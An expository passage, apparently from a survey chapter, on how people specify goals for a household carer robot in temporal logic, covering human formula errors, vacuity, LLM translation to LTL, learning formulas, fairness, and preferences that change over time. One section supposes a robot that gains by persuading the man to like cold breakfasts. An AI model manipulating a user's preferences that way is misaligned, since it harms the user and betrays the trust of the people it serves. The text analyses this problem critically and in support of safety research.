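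### How often people get formulas wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their research after a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They first had 90 students write questions for each other to find out which ones caused trouble. They then gave the most revealing questions to three other groups, all of whom already knew some LTL. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

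| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out an "always". A later study, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues' *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, added another typical one. Asked for "red is on exactly once", 14 people described how the trajectory should end but forgot to restrict how it begins. Here are both mistakes in the robot's house, where `give` is true at the steps at which the robot gives the medicine:

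| Wish | Intended formula | Written formula | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once the robot has given the medicine, the car keys stay locked away. | `G (give → G locked)` | `G (give → locked)` | The keys are free again one step later. |
| The robot gives the medicine exactly once. | `¬give U (give ∧ N G ¬give)` | `F (give ∧ X G ¬give)` | The man gets two doses. |

The second written formula is true of a plan with two doses because only steps without medicine follow the *last* dose. It is also false of a plan that ends with its only dose, since X requires a next state.

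In the later study, students on a course about LTLf got 21 to 25 per cent of the formulas wrong, and novices on an embedded-systems course got 63 to 66 per cent wrong. People from a symposium on finite-trace logics, some of them world experts, got 34 per cent wrong. This doesn't show that they were worse than the LTLf students, because many had only 15 minutes and each answered a random selection of the questions.

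Some of the "wrong" answers in the first study were fair readings of the English. For "Blue will turn on", the researchers expected `F blue`, but some people wrote `¬blue ∧ F blue`, because a light that is already on can't turn on. Greenman and colleagues labelled such answers reasonable variants and reworded the questions. In a household, nobody has a reference formula to check against, and the robot would follow one of the two readings.

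Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested people on a task closer to what a robot's owner needs to do. Their 62 participants, 13 of whom knew formal methods well, saw a simple game of capture the flag and a set of rules in signal temporal logic. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the rules would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy the rules. Participants were right in 45 per cent of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would give 33 per cent.

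Whether participants saw the rules as formulas, indented English text or a decision tree made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Participants tended to approve rules, so they did well on good ones but were more often wrong than right on rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that they may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but were just as confident when wrong.

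A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested active learning, a standard teaching method, with and without feedback. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, and neither version differed significantly from no active learning. These experiments bear on faithfulness more directly than translation exercises do, because they test whether people can tell that a specification will bring about a given result. But the experimenters chose the result, and people may be better at spotting threats to something they want themselves.

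### Satisfaction without substance

A robot can satisfy a correctly written formula in a way that nobody intended. For example, a robot that never uses the stove satisfies W3, `G (stove → F ¬stove)`, because it never needs to turn the stove off. This is called *vacuous* satisfaction. Finite trajectories can satisfy some formulas only vacuously. The formula `G (red → X (¬red ∧ X red))`, which resembles a rule for a blinking light, requires another red light two steps after each one, so no finite trajectory with a red light can satisfy it. Seven answers in Greenman and colleagues' later study did not account for this.

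A vacuity check makes the required response impossible and tests the trajectory again. For W3, this means replacing the inner `¬stove` with `false`. The result, `G (stove → F false)`, is equivalent to `G ¬stove`, which requires that the stove is never on. The four-step plan that gives the medicine and cleans the kitchen without serving breakfast still passes, so it satisfies W3 vacuously. Plan B fails the new test, so it satisfies W3 only because the stove is later turned off.

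Whether vacuity is a problem depends on the wish. The family won't mind if the stove stays cold, and W2 is supposed to hold because the robot keeps away from the nursery. But if they ask that the robot come whenever the man rings his bell, a robot that unplugs the bell also satisfies the rule. The check can detect that the rule was never triggered, but the family has to judge whether that is acceptable.

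Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, applied the check to policies that agents had learned by trial and error. In the main example, an agent crosses a grid with holes and must satisfy `F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset)`. The last part requires it to visit a reset square if it ever enters an activation square. One eight-move route goes through both squares and another avoids the activation square. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward, so ordinary success figures don't distinguish them. Bacchiani therefore computes a vacuity score, the share of a policy's successful trajectories that never trigger the reset requirement.

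Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards and compared their scores with those of equally successful policies. Policies rewarded only for satisfying the formula scored 0.24 higher on average. Those also rewarded for progress towards satisfying it scored 0.17 lower, and those trained with the ordinary task reward showed no clear difference. In a taxi task, every policy avoided the situation that would have triggered a maintenance rule, whichever reward it was trained with.

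Bacchiani proves that weakening a rule, retraining and comparing the results can be a misleading test of whether the rule influenced training. If some policy satisfies the full formula with certainty, it also satisfies the weaker one with certainty and is optimal for both. Any difference between the two trained policies may then come from which optimal policy the learner found. In 173 published specifications, there were 4,526 places where a formula could be weakened, and only 631 passed even the preliminary checks for such a test. Training influence can be measured with a better-designed comparison, since two incompatible objectives, one requiring a visit to the activation square and one forbidding it, did produce clearly different behaviour.

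All of this concerns the link between formula and behaviour. An agent can exercise every clause of the wrong formula.

### Patterns and language models

Users who find formulas hard to write can choose them from a list. Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published the best-known catalogue of patterns in 1999. Each pattern is a formula with blanks. The user fills in the blanks and picks a scope, such as the whole trajectory or the part between two events. PDDL3's operators work in much the same way. W1 is an example of "precedence", W2 of "absence" and W3 of "response". Of 555 specifications that Dwyer and colleagues collected, 92 per cent fitted one of the patterns. In experiments with 216 participants, Christoph Czepa and Uwe Zdun found patterns easier to understand than LTL.

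Patterns prevent mistakes such as leaving out "always", but the user can still choose the wrong pattern. If the family picks "response" for W1, they get `G (breakfast → F medicine)`, which plan A satisfies although it gives the medicine first.

Language models could spare people even this choice, because they accept goals stated in ordinary words. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the models usually produce grammatical formulas but often the wrong ones, and that no study has reported an error rate below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks. It also warns that a model checker may report no violations when it tests an unsafe plan against a wrong formula.

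The broadest recent test is in Bayat, Ozay and colleagues' *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026). They generated random LTL formulas, turned them into stilted English by fixed rules and had three language models paraphrase the results, producing 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69 per cent correctly and GPT-5.5 67 per cent. Accuracy fell as formulas became longer and more deeply nested.

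Random formulas are a harsh test, since people rarely need nine nested temporal operators to state a goal. On an older benchmark with a small set of hand-made templates, the same two models got 76 and 74 per cent, although the benchmark's creators had reported 95 to 100 per cent for abstract translation. Many apparent translation errors came from faulty English paraphrases. The researchers inspected by hand each paraphrase that no model translated correctly, and rewrote 29 per cent of all paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten points. Because they reviewed only these failures, a faulty paraphrase would have stayed in the data if any model happened to produce the expected formula from it.

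Requirements from real projects bring other kinds of error:

- **"Unless".** *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems to study how language models go wrong. In its examples GPT-4o, by now an old model, lost timing that the text only implied and misread "unless". If the robot should stay at its dock unless the bell rings, the family means `(dock U ring) ∨ G dock`. Read as a simple negation, the sentence becomes `G (¬ring → dock)`, and the robot has to be back at its dock as soon as the ringing stops.
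- **Direction.** In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models handled most requirements well, but on one of them several models wrote the "if … then" the wrong way round. For W1 this would give `H (breakfast → Y O medicine)`, which accepts plan A and rejects plan B.
- **Vocabulary.** The robot only understands propositions that exist in its domain. When *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) gave models a fixed list of them, GPT-4o got 15 per cent of formulas right with five examples, and the paper's own system got 28 per cent. The general models often used names that weren't on the list or invented new ones. Newer models may do better at this.

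All these figures measure agreement with a reference formula, which is sometimes a poor standard. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that one benchmark contains the sentence "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". The sentence was unclear even when read with its reference formula, yet any other translation counts as an error.

Bayat and colleagues' system therefore asks the user. It translates the generated formula back into English by fixed rules, which can't introduce new mistakes of interpretation, and builds a controller only after the user confirms the sentence. But Siu and colleagues' participants did no better with English than with symbols and tended to approve whatever they saw, so the user's confirmation is weaker evidence than it seems that the formula matches what they want.

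### Learning a formula from examples

People can show what they want by labeling example trajectories as good or bad instead of describing it. A program then looks for a formula that holds on the good trajectories and fails on the bad ones, usually preferring short formulas. Suppose the family marks plan A as bad and the same work in plan B's order, with the robot going through the hall, as good. W1 fits both examples, but so do "no medicine until the stove has been on" (`¬medicine U stove`) and "the stove is on in the third state after the start". A robot that learned `¬medicine U stove` would not give the medicine after a cold breakfast.

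Separating the candidates takes a trajectory on which they disagree, such as one in which the robot serves bread without using the stove and then gives the medicine. More examples of the kind already given won't help. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two readings of "*x* until *y*". The first requires *x* to become false when *y* becomes true, while the second, used in LTL, lets *x* stay true. Someone who accepts a trajectory on which *x* is still true when *y* becomes true can't mean the first.

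Asking people to judge such trajectories shows what they want more directly than a translation test does, because they judge concrete courses of events for themselves. But their answers can only be used to choose between candidate formulas, so this method doesn't help when no formula captures what someone wants.

Demonstrations are harder to learn from because they usually contain no bad examples, so even the formula `true` fits all of them. Ankit Shah and colleagues therefore proposed a Bayesian method in 2018 that favours formulas few other trajectories would satisfy, and returns several formulas with their probabilities. In 2020 they showed how to plan with such a list without first choosing one formula, and had a robot set a dinner table.

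Suppose the family says "medicine right after breakfast", and the robot considers three readings:

| Reading | Probability |
|---|---|
| the medicine comes immediately after cooking | 0.40 |
| the stove is off before the medicine | 0.35 |
| the kitchen is clean before the medicine | 0.25 |

The robot can satisfy the last two readings together, but not the first with either of them, because the stove is still on and the kitchen is dirty right after cooking. If it follows the *most likely* formula, it gives the medicine immediately and has a 40 per cent chance of doing what the family meant. If it maximises the total probability of the formulas it satisfies, which Shah and colleagues call *minimum regret*, it turns off the stove and cleans first, and the chance rises to 60 per cent. They also considered maximising the number of satisfied formulas regardless of probability, and ignoring the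 least likely ones up to an agreed level of risk. Each criterion defines a reward on the product of the domain and the formulas' automata, so ordinary methods for Markov decision processes can find the policy.

Such a policy is more cautious than one that relies on a single formula, but its 60 per cent is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. If the correct reading isn't on the list, the robot can satisfy every listed formula and still do the wrong thing.

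### Explaining a verdict and revising the goal

A mistake in a formula often becomes visible only when the robot rejects a plan that seemed fine, or accepts one that didn't. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, define two kinds of explanation for such verdicts. A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts about the trajectory that guarantees the verdict whatever the other facts are. A *minimal change* is a set of facts that, if altered, would reverse the verdict. No fact in either set is superfluous, and every sufficient reason shares at least one fact with every minimal change. The researchers computed both with an answer-set solver and tested the method on real event logs.

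Plan A breaks W1. One sufficient reason is that the man has had his medicine in state 3 and there was no breakfast in states 0, 1 and 2. One minimal change is to delay the medicine, so that "medicine given" is false in states 3, 4 and 5. Another is to put breakfast on the table in state 2. This also satisfies the formula, but the robot has only just reached the kitchen and can't have cooked anything. The explanations treat every fact as freely changeable, so they clarify the formula but not what the robot could have done. Finding wishes that conflict within the domain requires a planner, as described earlier.

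They can also expose a badly written formula. One of Fionda and colleagues' examples requires a delivery robot to charge in the step after its battery runs low, `G (low → X charge)`. If the battery is low in the last state, that alone is a sufficient reason for a violation, because no next state exists. If the robot's owner doesn't want this case to count as a violation, the formula should use weak next.

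Once the family knows what is wrong, they have to change the goal, which is awkward in ordinary temporal logic. Suppose they want to let the robot enter the nursery during W2's forbidden hours if the smoke alarm sounds. They can't do this by adding another formula with "and", because that can only rule out more trajectories. They have to rewrite the old formula.

Baral and Zhao, who had also worked on quantifiers over strategies, designed *nonmonotonic* goal languages for this purpose in 2007 and 2008. In a nonmonotonic language, adding a statement can make a previously unacceptable trajectory acceptable. The user writes a rule that holds normally and gives its exceptions a label, which later rules can fill in. The family's revisions might go like this:

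| What the family adds | Resulting LTL formula |
|---|---|
| The robot normally stays out of the nursery while the baby sleeps. | `G ((nursery ∧ asleep) → false)` |
| Exception: the smoke alarm is sounding. | `G ((nursery ∧ asleep) → smoke)` |
| Exception to the exception: the father is already there. | `G ((nursery ∧ asleep) → (smoke ∧ ¬father))` |

Until someone adds an exception, the label counts as false and the rule is strict. The family never edits an old line. A program can translate the whole set into LTL, so existing planners can use it.

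The languages distinguish a *weak* exception, which suspends the rule, from a *strong* one, which requires the opposite. With the weak exception in the table, the robot *may* enter when the alarm sounds. If the family wants it to go in and fetch the baby, they need a strong exception. In the 2007 language, the person writing a rule had to declare in advance which kind of exception it would allow. The 2008 version removed this restriction and added exceptions to exceptions. The 2008 version suits people who discover what they want by watching the robot get it wrong, though each correction is a small specification that can also contain mistakes.

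## What people want over time and what the formalisms can say

Rewriting a formula helps only if some formula can express what the person wants. LTLf cannot express "take a tablet on every even day" unless one extra proposition is added. Other wishes require a number instead of a proposition, and for some the hard part is deciding what the person wants.

### Equal time

Suppose the robot also reads to two older children, Ella and Leo, and their parents want it to read to each the same number of times. No finite automaton can check this if trajectories can be arbitrarily long. An automaton with 100 states must be in the same state after two different numbers of readings to Ella between 0 and 100, say 40 and 70. If the robot then reads to Leo 40 times, the automaton accepts both trajectories or rejects both, although the numbers of readings are equal in only one of them.

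A single numeric variable is enough to express the goal of reading to both children equally often. `balance` starts at 0, goes up by 1 when the robot reads to Ella and down by 1 when it reads to Leo, and the goal is `balance = 0`. The stricter wish that neither child is ever more than one reading ahead is easier to express because it needs only four automaton states: "Ella ahead", "level", "Leo ahead" and "broken".

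But a fair total at the end may not satisfy the parents. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. The table shows how many doses each country has received by the end of each month.

| Month | First schedule: A / B | Second schedule: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 / 0 | 10,000 / 10,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 / 0 | 20,000 / 20,000 |
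| 3 | 40,000 / 20,000 | 30,000 / 30,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 / 40,000 | 40,000 / 40,000 |

Both schedules end equally, but under the first, country B waits two months for its first dose. Alamdari and colleagues describe such cases with a *status function*, which gives each person's or country's standing after any history, and an *aggregation function*, which turns these standings into a fairness score. One can apply them only at the end, at regular intervals, after every step, or whenever some condition holds, such as after each million doses.

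It also matters whether a score measures the gap between people before or after adding up over time. If the robot reads to Ella, Leo, Ella and Leo, Ella is ahead twice and Leo never is. If it reads to Ella, Leo, Leo and Ella, each child is ahead once. A score that adds the size of the gap after every reading is 2 for both orders, because it ignores who was ahead. Alamdari and colleagues also define a measure that first adds up, for each person, how far they were above or below the average at each step. Ella's sum is +1 and Leo's is −1 in the first order, and both are 0 in the second.

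Alamdari and colleagues prove that finite memory is enough exactly when the status function has finitely many values and a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to each value. Counts without an upper limit don't meet this condition, but many tasks end before that matters. With 24 doughnuts and three children, for example, only 2,925 combinations of counts are possible. In a simulated doughnut shop with five customers, an agent that stored everyone's count achieved higher fairness scores than agents with other kinds of memory. It also learned from counts it hadn't experienced, much as agents with reward machines do.

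In tasks that last for years, one can let old events fade, as the title of *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) suggests. If the robot multiplies `balance` by 0.9 before each reading, `balance` stays between -10 and 10. But a child whom the robot long ago neglected for a month no longer gets anything extra.

So the languages can express equal time once they include numbers. The parents still have to decide whether to count readings or minutes, and whether Leo should catch up after a week at his grandmother's.

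### Improvement, spread and endings

A planner that adds up rewards values each step separately, and one that discounts them also favours having good things early. *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1993) found that people's choices often fit neither pattern. When 95 students were asked about free dinners, 86 per cent preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of these, 80 per cent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when the students could have both dinners, a month apart, 57 per cent put the French one last.

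Loewenstein and Prelec also asked 48 museum visitors to schedule two weekend visits, one to an unpleasant aunt and one to friends:

| Dates of the two visits | Chose the aunt first |
|---|---|
| this weekend and the next | 90% |
| this weekend and in 26 weeks | 52% |
| in 26 weeks and in 27 weeks | 83% |

The wish to end on a good note was strong only when the visits were close enough together to feel like a sequence.

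People also like to spread good things out. Another 51 visitors imagined five Saturdays with one French dinner and the rest at home, and 88 per cent preferred the French dinner on the third Saturday to the first. Loewenstein and Prelec then put a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday in both options, and 51 per cent now wanted the French dinner on the first. At least 20 people must have changed their choice. If people valued the five weeks by adding up the value of each Saturday, nobody would have changed, because the fifth Saturday is the same in both options.

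Their model adds two terms to the sum. Let *u*ₜ be the enjoyment in period *t* out of *n*. Then

*d*ₜ = (*t*/*n*)(*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ) − (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₜ)

is the amount by which enjoyment so far falls short of an even share. A positive *d*ₜ means that the better part is still to come. The value of the sequence is Σ*u*ₜ + βΣ*d*ₜ + σΣ|*d*ₜ|, where a positive β rewards improvement and a negative σ penalises uneven spacing. The next table applies this to three weekends, with β = 0.1 and σ = −0.3. A dinner at home has the value 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster 2.

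| Sequence | Total enjoyment | Improvement | Unevenness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, home, home | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| home, French, home | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| French, home, lobster | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| home, French, lobster | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |

The lobster reverses the order of the other two dinners, as it did for many of the visitors.

A planner given the number of weekends and the total enjoyment in advance can compute this value by tracking the time, the enjoyment so far and a running score. If the total isn't known in advance, the planner must also store when the enjoyment occurred, because a later treat changes what an even share would have been.

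Choosing β is harder, because the same students were impatient about a single dinner and patient about a pair of dinners. Preferences may also depend on the kind of outcome. Loewenstein and Prelec cite a study in which most people preferred rising wages to falling ones, but *Better is worse, worse is better* reports the opposite result for plain payments in a small classroom survey. Most students surveyed would rather receive 300 yuan in 26 weeks and 200 in 52 weeks than the reverse.

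### Pain and the memory of pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 men put one hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began the same way, but the men then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When the men had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 chose the long one. In a second experiment without continuous ratings of discomfort, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

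The average of discomfort at the worst moment and at the last moment predicts such judgements fairly well. On a scale from 0 to 14, average discomfort after 60 seconds was about 8.4 in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 in the last half-minute of the long one. If the 60-second level counts as the worst moment, the short trial scores about 8.4 and the long trial about 7. Of the 11 men who felt little or no relief at the end of the long trial, 5 favoured that trial and 6 the short one, as this rule would predict.

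Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues combined 174 results in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022) and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-and-end scores and people's later judgements of an experience. The length of the experience had almost no effect. But the average over the experience predicted the judgements about as well as the peak-and-end scores did, so the studies don't show that people attend only to the peak and the end.

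A planner needs only one extra variable, `worst`, to compute a peak-and-end score. After each step, `worst` becomes the larger of its old value and the current discomfort. The final score is the average of `worst` and the discomfort in the last state. If the man's discomfort is 8 throughout while the robot changes his bandage, the score is 8. If the robot then presses lightly on the wound for another minute, at a discomfort of 4, the score drops to 6, so a planner that minimises the score will add the pressing.

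Whether it should depends on the man's interests. Kahneman and colleagues call their subjects' choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone whose hand was already in the water would have chosen another half-minute there over a dry towel. But they also mention that memories of a treatment can affect a patient's morale and willingness to continue it. A man who dreads the next bandage change may refuse it. The family could therefore give the planner separate weighted costs for total discomfort and remembered discomfort.

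Letting the man choose the weights isn't enough, because his answer may depend on when he is asked. Kahneman and colleagues expect most patients to refuse extra pain whose only benefit is a better memory of the procedure, but they expect patients who have experienced both versions to prefer the longer one. They leave open which choice should count.

### Whether a good life is a sum of good moments

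Philosophers have a related dispute about whether the value of a life is the sum of its well-being from moment to moment. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman argues that it isn't. He compares a life that starts in deprivation and ends in contentment with one that starts happily and ends in misery, and thinks most people would judge the first life better even if both contain the same total well-being.

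*It's Not the Slope that Matters* replies that other judgements can explain this preference. It compares a life that rises through stages valued at 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 with one that falls through the same values in reverse. At any point in either life, it is better to have good things ahead and bad things behind, and the rising life does better on both counts. But these judgements don't favour a rising slope as such. Someone halfway through the falling life would also want things to improve from then on, which would make the whole life V-shaped.

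This is a good reply to the view that the slope itself has value, but Velleman argues instead that a later event can change the meaning of an earlier one. In his example, a politician struggles for years and then either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires. His well-being may rise by the same amount in both cases, but only the election makes the struggle worthwhile. Velleman makes the same point by comparing a marriage whose difficult years lead to happiness with a divorce followed by a happy second marriage.

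Trajectory languages evaluate the whole sequence, so they can represent later events changing the value of earlier ones. A formula can require that struggle comes before success. It can't express that the success came *from* the struggle unless the domain has a proposition such as `earned`. Adding the proposition is easy, but somebody then has to specify when an action makes it true, and to do that they must decide which efforts deserve credit.

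### Wishes about several trajectories at once

Some wishes concern a strategy's possible trajectories taken together. Suppose the man takes a tablet on some mornings and doesn't want the neighbour, who can see the medicine cupboard through the window, to know which ones. The robot can protect him by going to the cupboard every morning, so that the neighbour sees the same thing whether or not a tablet is due.

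No condition on single trajectories can express this wish. If every trajectory in a set meets such a condition, the condition still holds when we remove some of them. But if we remove the mornings on which the robot goes to the cupboard and gives no tablet, the neighbour can infer from a visit to the cupboard that the man has taken a tablet.

In 2008 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a condition on a whole set of trajectories. The logic HyperLTL, which Clarkson and others proposed in 2014, adds quantifiers over trajectories to LTL:

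`∀π ∃π′ (G (cupboard[π] ↔ cupboard[π′]) ∧ (F tablet[π] ↔ ¬F tablet[π′]))`

For every trajectory π, there must be a trajectory π′ with the same visits to the cupboard in which the man takes a tablet if and only if he doesn't take one in π.

Risk and equal chances also depend on how likely each trajectory is. Suppose one strategy always gives the medicine at minute 10 and another always gives it at minute 50. The variance of the time is 0 under each strategy, but 400 if the robot tosses a coin to choose between them. The variance therefore cannot be the average of a score given to each trajectory, because the coin toss would then also score 0. However, many people who worry about risk mainly want to avoid long delays. A penalty that grows with the square of the delay captures that preference, and it can be computed for each trajectory separately.

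As explained earlier, no single reward can guarantee two residents an equal chance at the last egg. The family can instead require that each resident get the egg with probability at least 0.5. Since there is only one egg, both probabilities must then be exactly 0.5. Linear programming can find a strategy that meets both requirements, provided the robot may choose at random.

The wish to keep an option open, such as a robot always being able to return to its dock, can be expressed if the planner knows the domain. A trajectory alone doesn't show whether the robot *could* have returned, but the planner can work backwards from the dock and mark every state from which a return is possible. With `can-return` as a proposition that is true in exactly these states, the wish becomes `G can-return`.

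### Preferences that change

So far each wish has stayed the same while the robot carries it out. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz studied people whose preferences change just because time passes. Suppose the man has a box of chocolates. Eating them alone on day 10 would give him 6 units of pleasure, and sharing them with his daughter on day 12 would give him 10. He divides the pleasure of each option by one plus the number of days he has to wait.

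| Judged on | Alone on day 10 | Shared on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| day 0 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 10/13 = 0.77 |
| day 10 | 6/1 = 6 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

On day 0 he tells the robot to keep the box closed until his daughter comes, but on day 10 he wants it open. A discount factor of 0.9 per day wouldn't cause this reversal, because the ratio between the two values would stay the same every day. Strotz described how someone who foresees the change can either bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan they will still be willing to follow later.

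A formula can express either instruction, to keep the box closed until day 12 or to obey the latest request. An advocate of fixed formulas could fairly say that a language needs to do no more than this, and that the man should choose between the two on day 0. But on day 10 he disputes that his day-0 self should have the last word.

The problem gets worse if the robot can influence what he wants. Say he rates a hot breakfast at 10 and a cold one at 4, and cooking costs the robot 3. If the robot spends a month praising cold breakfasts, his rating for them rises to 9. A robot that maximises his satisfaction at the time, minus its own costs, does better by persuading him, since 9 is more than 10 − 3. If the robot used his original ratings, it would lose this incentive, but it would also keep cooking hot breakfasts even if he came to like cold ones by himself.

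In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) study decision problems in which the reward function can change, including through the agent's own actions. They argue that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing its users. They compare eight definitions of good behaviour for changing preferences and find that each either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

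One could judge the robot by the preferences the man would have had without its influence. This lets his preferences change naturally and rules out manipulation, so it seems better than always using his original ratings. But it requires a comparison with a trajectory that never happens, and somebody has to define "without its influence" for a robot that has served him breakfast for years.

### Wishes nobody mentioned

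Weld and Etzioni's rules against disturbing things protect only the conditions someone has listed. If the robot leaves a box in the hall and the daughter can't get past with the pram, it breaks no rule the family wrote down.

Several researchers have therefore looked for a general default. In 2022 Toryn Klassen and colleagues defined side effects by how a plan changes other agents' ability to act, and translated avoiding them into ordinary planning with action costs. Under this definition, the box in the hall counts against a plan because it prevents the daughter from doing something she could do before. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives a learning agent an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The method avoids rewarding the agent for interfering with changes it didn't cause.

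These methods are the best reply to the complaint that no one can list every wish, because a single rule covers boxes, spills and broken vases. Someone still has to choose which people and tasks the planner considers. If it considers only the robot's own future tasks, and the robot can drive around the box, it ignores the daughter's pram. The family also has to weigh side effects against the task when the robot can't avoid them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a car that must drive through puddles because every road to its destination has them.

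Some harms don't make anything impossible. If the robot tidies the man's glasses into a drawer, he can still reach them, but he doesn't know where they are. Klassen and colleagues studied such *epistemic* side effects in 2023. To avoid them, the robot needs a model of what people believe as well as what they can do.

### Values that a ranking leaves out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences don't fully account for what people value. Preferences don't capture the meaning of values such as honesty or care, they argue, and a single utility function ignores the possibility that some values have no common measure. Partial rankings, discussed earlier, partly address the second objection. They don't address the first, because even a partial ranking records only which plan is better, not why.

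Suppose the man refuses his medicine, and both his children rank hiding it in his porridge below letting him go without it. One thinks deceiving him is wrong, and the other worries that he might taste it. They agree about this plan but would disagree if the medicine had no taste. A ranking of *all* possible trajectories would show the difference, since it would include the one with tasteless medicine, but no family can rank every trajectory in advance. To extend their ranking to a new case, the children need to know the reasons behind it.

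Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, negotiated by the people affected. Planning languages can express such standards as hard constraints, which need not represent anyone's preferences. For a carer robot, one standard might be `H (give → Y O consent)`, which means that the robot gives medicine only after the man has agreed to it. This has the same form as W1, so any planner that can enforce W1 can enforce it. The people negotiating the standard would spend most of their time deciding what makes `consent` true, for instance whether a nod from a confused man is enough.
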